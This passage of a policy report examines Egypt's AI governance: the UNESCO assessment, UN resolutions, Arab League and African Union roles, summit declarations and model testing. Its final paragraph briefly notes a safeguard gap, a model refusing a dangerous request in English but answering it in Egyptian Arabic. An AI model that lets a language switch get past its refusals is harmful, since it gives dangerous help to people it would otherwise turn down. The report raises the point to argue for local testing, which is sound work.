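The communications ministry helped to assess a field that it leads, which has practical advantages. The ministry knows which projects exist and can ask other departments for data that an outside researcher might never obtain. It also has a reason to admit shortages of money, skills or equipment, because UNESCO uses the findings to decide what help to offer.

The ministry has much less reason to volunteer evidence that the state misuses AI, and UNESCO asks for little of it. The legal and social questions in its method don't cover government use of AI for mass surveillance or social scoring, although the Recommendation opposes both. The closest question is whether the government tells people when AI systems profile them or make decisions about them in public services. Egypt could therefore receive a favourable report even if nobody has examined how its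 police use facial recognition.

An independent lead expert reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since he depends on officials for much of his information and the government helps shape the roadmap. Civil society groups could supply what officials leave out, if the national team includes groups willing to criticise the government. The EU's praise for Egypt's "growing leadership in ethical AI governance" is weak evidence, because the EU funded the work and wants closer digital co-operation with Egypt.

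The assessment is probably most reliable on facts outsiders can check, such as whether a law exists or how many people use the internet. It is less reliable on whether policies work. The method includes repeated questions about whether anyone has evaluated a law or strategy, but much of Egypt's AI policy was too new in 2025 for useful answers. For example, the regulations under the data protection law came out two months after the launch.

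Countries can ask UNESCO to reassess them and measure their progress against the roadmap. A second assessment of Egypt could examine how the data protection centre handles complaints and whether ministries carry out ethical impact assessments before introducing AI systems.

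## What part does Egypt take in UN talks, regional bodies and AI summits?

Egypt supports the UN's work on AI, chairs an Arab working group on AI governance and contributed to the African Union's AI strategy. It has been much less visible at the international AI summits that began in 2023, and did not endorse the declarations of the first three. Its ministers mostly ask for developing countries to have access to AI and a say in the rules.

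### Resolutions in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, adopted two broad resolutions on civilian AI in 2024 and another in August 2025. These resolutions are non-binding recommendations. A country can sponsor a draft by adding its name when the draft is submitted or any time before the Assembly adopts it.

Egypt became a sponsor of the first resolution, which the United States led, after the draft was submitted. The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) names 55 countries that submitted the draft, including Jordan, Kenya and Morocco, and lists Egypt among those that joined later. The Assembly adopted the text without a vote, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*.

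Egypt was earlier one of the 28 countries that submitted China's draft resolution on helping countries build up their AI skills and infrastructure (UN General Assembly, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, 2024).

Egypt's early support for the Chinese resolution more likely reflects the resolution's subject than a preference for China over the United States, since Egypt lacks chips, research money and experienced AI workers. China and the United States sponsored each other's resolutions, and four African countries (Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia) helped to submit both. The Chinese resolution ended up with over 140 sponsors, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*, so Egypt's sponsorship was not unusual.

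The American text covers government conduct in more detail. It calls on governments to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to people's rights. It also encourages impact assessments, human oversight and ways for people to seek redress when an automated decision harms them. A campaigner against AI in Egyptian courts could therefore cite a resolution that Egypt sponsored, though only as a political argument.

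The same resolution calls for helping developing countries with funding, training and computing power. But it provides for technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", so Egypt couldn't use it to demand technology from a company that didn't want to share it.

The 2025 resolution set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments and others discuss policy. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) records that the president of the Assembly submitted the draft, so Egypt could not have been listed among the countries submitting it. *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that the Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, so Egypt accepted it along with every other member.

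### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

One of the panel's 40 members, Mennatallah El-Assady, is Egyptian. The UN's *Panel Members* lists her under Egypt, although she works in Switzerland as an assistant professor of computer science at ETH Zürich and leads a laboratory on interactive visualisation. She told UNRIC, the UN's regional information centre, that the panel wanted to ensure "that humans are central to decision-making", according to *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*.

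The UN chose El-Assady and the panel's other members from more than 2,600 candidates, and they serve "in their personal capacity" for three years, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. El-Assady therefore doesn't speak for the Egyptian government, and her membership is little evidence of Egypt's policy.

The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Egypt therefore either voted in favour or was among the 72 of 193 members that didn't vote.

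The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. Egypt was also presiding over the WSIS Forum, a UN conference on digital development, in the city from 6 to 10 July. Raafat Hendy, who succeeded Amr Talaat as Egypt's communications minister, discussed AI and other subjects there with officials from Nigeria, the African Union and Estonia, a co-chair of the Dialogue, according to Egypt Independent's *ICT minister mulls bolstering AI, digital transformation partnerships in Geneva* (2026).

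The Dialogue's programme set aside time for heads of delegation to speak, according to the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, but there is no firm evidence that Egypt made a statement of its own.

Uruguay delivered a statement for the Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of well over 100 developing countries that includes Egypt. When the Assembly created the Dialogue in 2025, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the bloc, called for "full inclusion of developing countries in shaping the future of AI governance" and for help with building skills and institutions, according to the UN. The bloc's statements have to suit very different governments, so they are only a rough guide to what Egypt itself wants.

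The Dialogue's co-chairs later published a summary with similar themes. It calls for developing countries to be able to build, shape and govern AI, not just have access to it, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

### What Egypt asks for

The fullest recent account of Egypt's own position comes from a speech to the G7, a group of seven large, wealthy democracies that doesn't include Egypt. Egypt's foreign minister, Badr Abdelatty, addressed a session on AI governance at the group's ministerial meeting in Paris on 9 November 2026. The Egyptian newspapers Al-Shorouk and El Watan both covered the speech. *وزير الخارجية يستعرض رؤية مصر لحوكمة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالاجتماع الوزاري لمجموعة السبع* (2026), from the Egyptian outlet Veto, gives more detail, but it summarises the speech and doesn't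 quote it.

According to Veto, Abdelatty made these requests:

- International rules on AI should be comprehensive and balanced, and should ensure that every country benefits.
- African and Arab countries should take an effective part in developing AI as well as in governing it.
- That work should take account of their national priorities and needs.

He also praised the UN's efforts and welcomed the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

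The communications minister has made similar points. Hendy (2026), in *Chair's Summary for the WSIS 2026 Forum*, said that no single government or organisation could steer digital change alone. Abdullah, in *Egypt's Communications Minister*, reports that Hendy has also called for fair access to advanced digital infrastructure so that Africa can develop according to its own priorities.

These requests fit Egypt's circumstances. Access to computing power is a practical problem for Egyptian start-ups, which have struggled to import AI chips. The preference for the UN also makes sense, because Egypt has the same vote there as the United States or China, but has no seat on the OECD Council and isn't a member of the Global Partnership on AI.

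The request about national priorities is harder to judge. It could mean more money for systems that work well in Arabic or for tools that help small farmers. A government could also use it to reject outside criticism of how its police or courts use AI. Veto's summary doesn't make clear which of these Abdelatty meant.

Veto's summary also leaves out the OECD AI Principles, one of the few formal AI commitments that Egypt shares with all seven G7 members. According to Veto, Abdelatty cited the National Council for AI, the national strategy and the 2026 governance framework as evidence of Egypt's progress. He may have mentioned the Principles in a passage that Veto omitted.

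President Sisi joined a session on the safe and rapid deployment of AI at the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June 2026. Veto reports, citing his spokesman, that the leaders and company heads there agreed that every country needs AI legislation. Egypt doesn't yet meet this standard because it still has only draft laws on AI. Attending as a guest didn't commit it to a deadline.

The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that Egypt joined in January 2024, issued a statement on the global governance of AI at their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They wanted the UN at the centre of international rules on AI, with respect for national sovereignty and better access to AI for developing countries. This is close to what Abdelatty told the G7. Egypt supported the statement as a member, but the statement set up no procedure for checking what each country does.

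### Autonomous weapons

Since UN talks on the subject in 2014, Egypt has supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Egypt signed the treaty in 1981 but has never ratified it, so it isn't bound by the existing rules, though it can still argue for a new ban in the talks.

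The General Assembly's committee on disarmament also debates these weapons. In a 2023 discussion, speakers warned that the chance to set limits was "rapidly closing", according to the UN's *Without Adequate Guardrails, Artificial Intelligence Threatens Global Security*. That December the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Egypt was not among the countries that opposed it or abstained, so it either voted in favour or didn't vote. Its votes on later resolutions are unconfirmed.

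Egypt's sponsorship of the American resolution in 2024 has no bearing on this question, because the UN General Assembly limited the resolution to "the non-military domain". It would not cover an Egyptian military drone that chose its own targets.

### The African Union

Egypt contributed to the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, launched in August 2024, but how much it contributed is uncertain. Egypt's Ministry of International Cooperation reports that its minister, Rania Al-Mashat, claimed a "pioneering role" in formulating the strategy. iAfrica attributes to her a more modest claim of an "active role in drafting" it. Both accounts appear to rest on her remarks, so they don't corroborate each other.

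Egyptian officials have also described the country as chair of an African Union working group on AI that did preparatory work for the strategy. That would support the stronger claim, but it is unclear how much of the text the group wrote or whether Egypt still chairs it. iAfrica reports that Egypt also represents North Africa on a separate advisory group that examines AI's implications for peace, security and governance.

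The continental strategy is a set of guidelines for African governments, not a treaty. Egypt's influence on the strategy is easier to see than the strategy's influence on Egypt, because Egypt already had a national AI strategy and a charter on responsible AI when it came out. Most African countries had neither, and an Egyptian official at a drafting meeting could have drawn on practical experience, including with projects that stalled for lack of a budget.

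### The Arab League

Egypt's best-documented regional role is in the Arab League. On 31 July 2026, Egypt won the chair of two working groups, one on AI governance and one on quantum computing, according to Egypt Independent's *Egypt wins chairmanship of AI governance, quantum computing working groups* (2026). They are two of the six working groups in a new Arab committee on AI and emerging technologies. Each group elects a chair and two deputies from among the member states.

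Egypt was closely involved in setting up the committee. At a session Egypt hosted in January 2026, Arab communications ministers decided to create it, and it first met at the Egyptian communications ministry in May. The committee held the July elections at its second meeting, in Tunisia.

The AI governance group's tasks are to write a guidance framework, develop technical tools, and find ways to apply the Arab Charter for AI Ethics. As chair, Egypt can influence which topics come first and whose draft the group starts from. It could, for example, propose the four risk tiers from its own March 2026 framework. If other Arab states agreed, a company selling a chatbot in several of them might face similar labelling rules in each.

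The Egypt Independent article comes from MENA, Egypt's state news agency, and presents the election as a sign of Arab trust in Egypt. This may be true, but the article doesn't mention who else stood or what the vote count was. The election was very recent, and there is no firm evidence yet that the group has produced anything. Anything it does produce will be guidance that each Arab government can adopt or ignore.

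The committee is also meant to present a common Arab position in international forums. This could give Egypt more influence in the Global Dialogue than it has alone, if the Gulf states, which have far more money to spend on AI, share its goals.

### The four AI summits

Since 2023, governments, AI companies and researchers have met at a series of summits. The summits first dealt with the dangers of the most advanced AI models and gradually took on wider subjects, such as jobs and development. Each produced at least one declaration that countries could endorse.

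The United Kingdom hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and almost certainly didn't invite Egypt. The British government later asked the 30 nations it had invited to nominate experts for its *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), and none of the nominees listed in the report represents Egypt. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are on the list. Egypt had adhered to the OECD AI Principles by then and none of those five had, so adherence evidently wasn't enough to get a country invited. Egypt is also not among the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration alongside the European Union.

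South Korea and the United Kingdom held the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. A small group of leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the European Union endorsed a separate statement on safety, innovation and inclusion. Egypt joined neither, and it is unknown whether any Egyptian official attended.

Egypt's absence from the Paris declaration of February 2025 is more surprising, because that text was about inclusive and sustainable AI and called for narrowing digital divides. About 60 countries and organisations signed it. Egypt wasn't on the list published at the summit, but Morocco, Nigeria and South Africa were. The African Union Commission also signed, but its signature doesn't commit the union's members.

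Egypt might still have attended the Paris summit. The United States and the United Kingdom both attended but declined to sign. Business Today Egypt's *MCITMin affirms commitment to global AI governance* reports that Talaat, then communications minister, described Egypt's second AI strategy at an international meeting after the strategy's launch in January 2025. It is unclear whether that meeting was the Paris summit.

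There is evidence that Egypt planned to take part in the New Delhi summit in February 2026. *Egypt's Raafat Hendy Represents Nation at Global AI Summit* (2026), an article on an obscure news site, reports that Hendy left Cairo on a three-day visit for the summit. Whether Egypt endorsed the New Delhi Declaration is unknown. Digital India's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) announced that the list of supporters had grown after the summit but didn't name the new countries, so an early list that omitted Egypt wouldn't settle the question.

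| Summit | Did Egypt attend? | Did Egypt endorse the declaration? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Almost certainly not invited | No | UK government; Bletchley Declaration |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Unknown | No | Seoul Declaration and ministerial statement |
| Paris, February 2025 | Unknown | Not on the list published at the summit | Paris statement |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Probably; the minister travelled to it | Unknown | *Egypt's Raafat Hendy Represents Nation at Global AI Summit*; Digital India |

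Missing the first three declarations had little legal effect on Egypt, as all of them were voluntary, but it may have left the country with fewer contacts and less information. For instance, the countries at Bletchley Park could nominate experts to advise on the scientific report, and so could comment on its account of AI risks before publication.

### Testing advanced models

The early summits also encouraged governments to set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that study advanced models and test, for example, whether they help people make biological weapons or break into computer networks. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of these institutes to share methods and run joint tests. Kenya was the only African founding member, and there is no firm evidence that Egypt has joined since.

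Egypt doesn't appear to have a comparable institute. Under the March 2026 framework, a state software engineering centre checks whether high-risk systems follow the rules. It could test whether a biometric system works as its developer claims, for example, but that requires different skills from finding dangerous abilities in a general-purpose model. The planned centre for responsible AI might take on such work, but its duties are still unclear.

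For now, Egypt probably depends on tests by developers and foreign institutes when its ministries or companies adopt the most advanced models. This is a reasonable way to save money, since most of those models come from the United States and China and testing them is expensive. But foreign testers may give little attention to problems that matter particularly in Egypt, such as a model that refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Egyptian Arabic.
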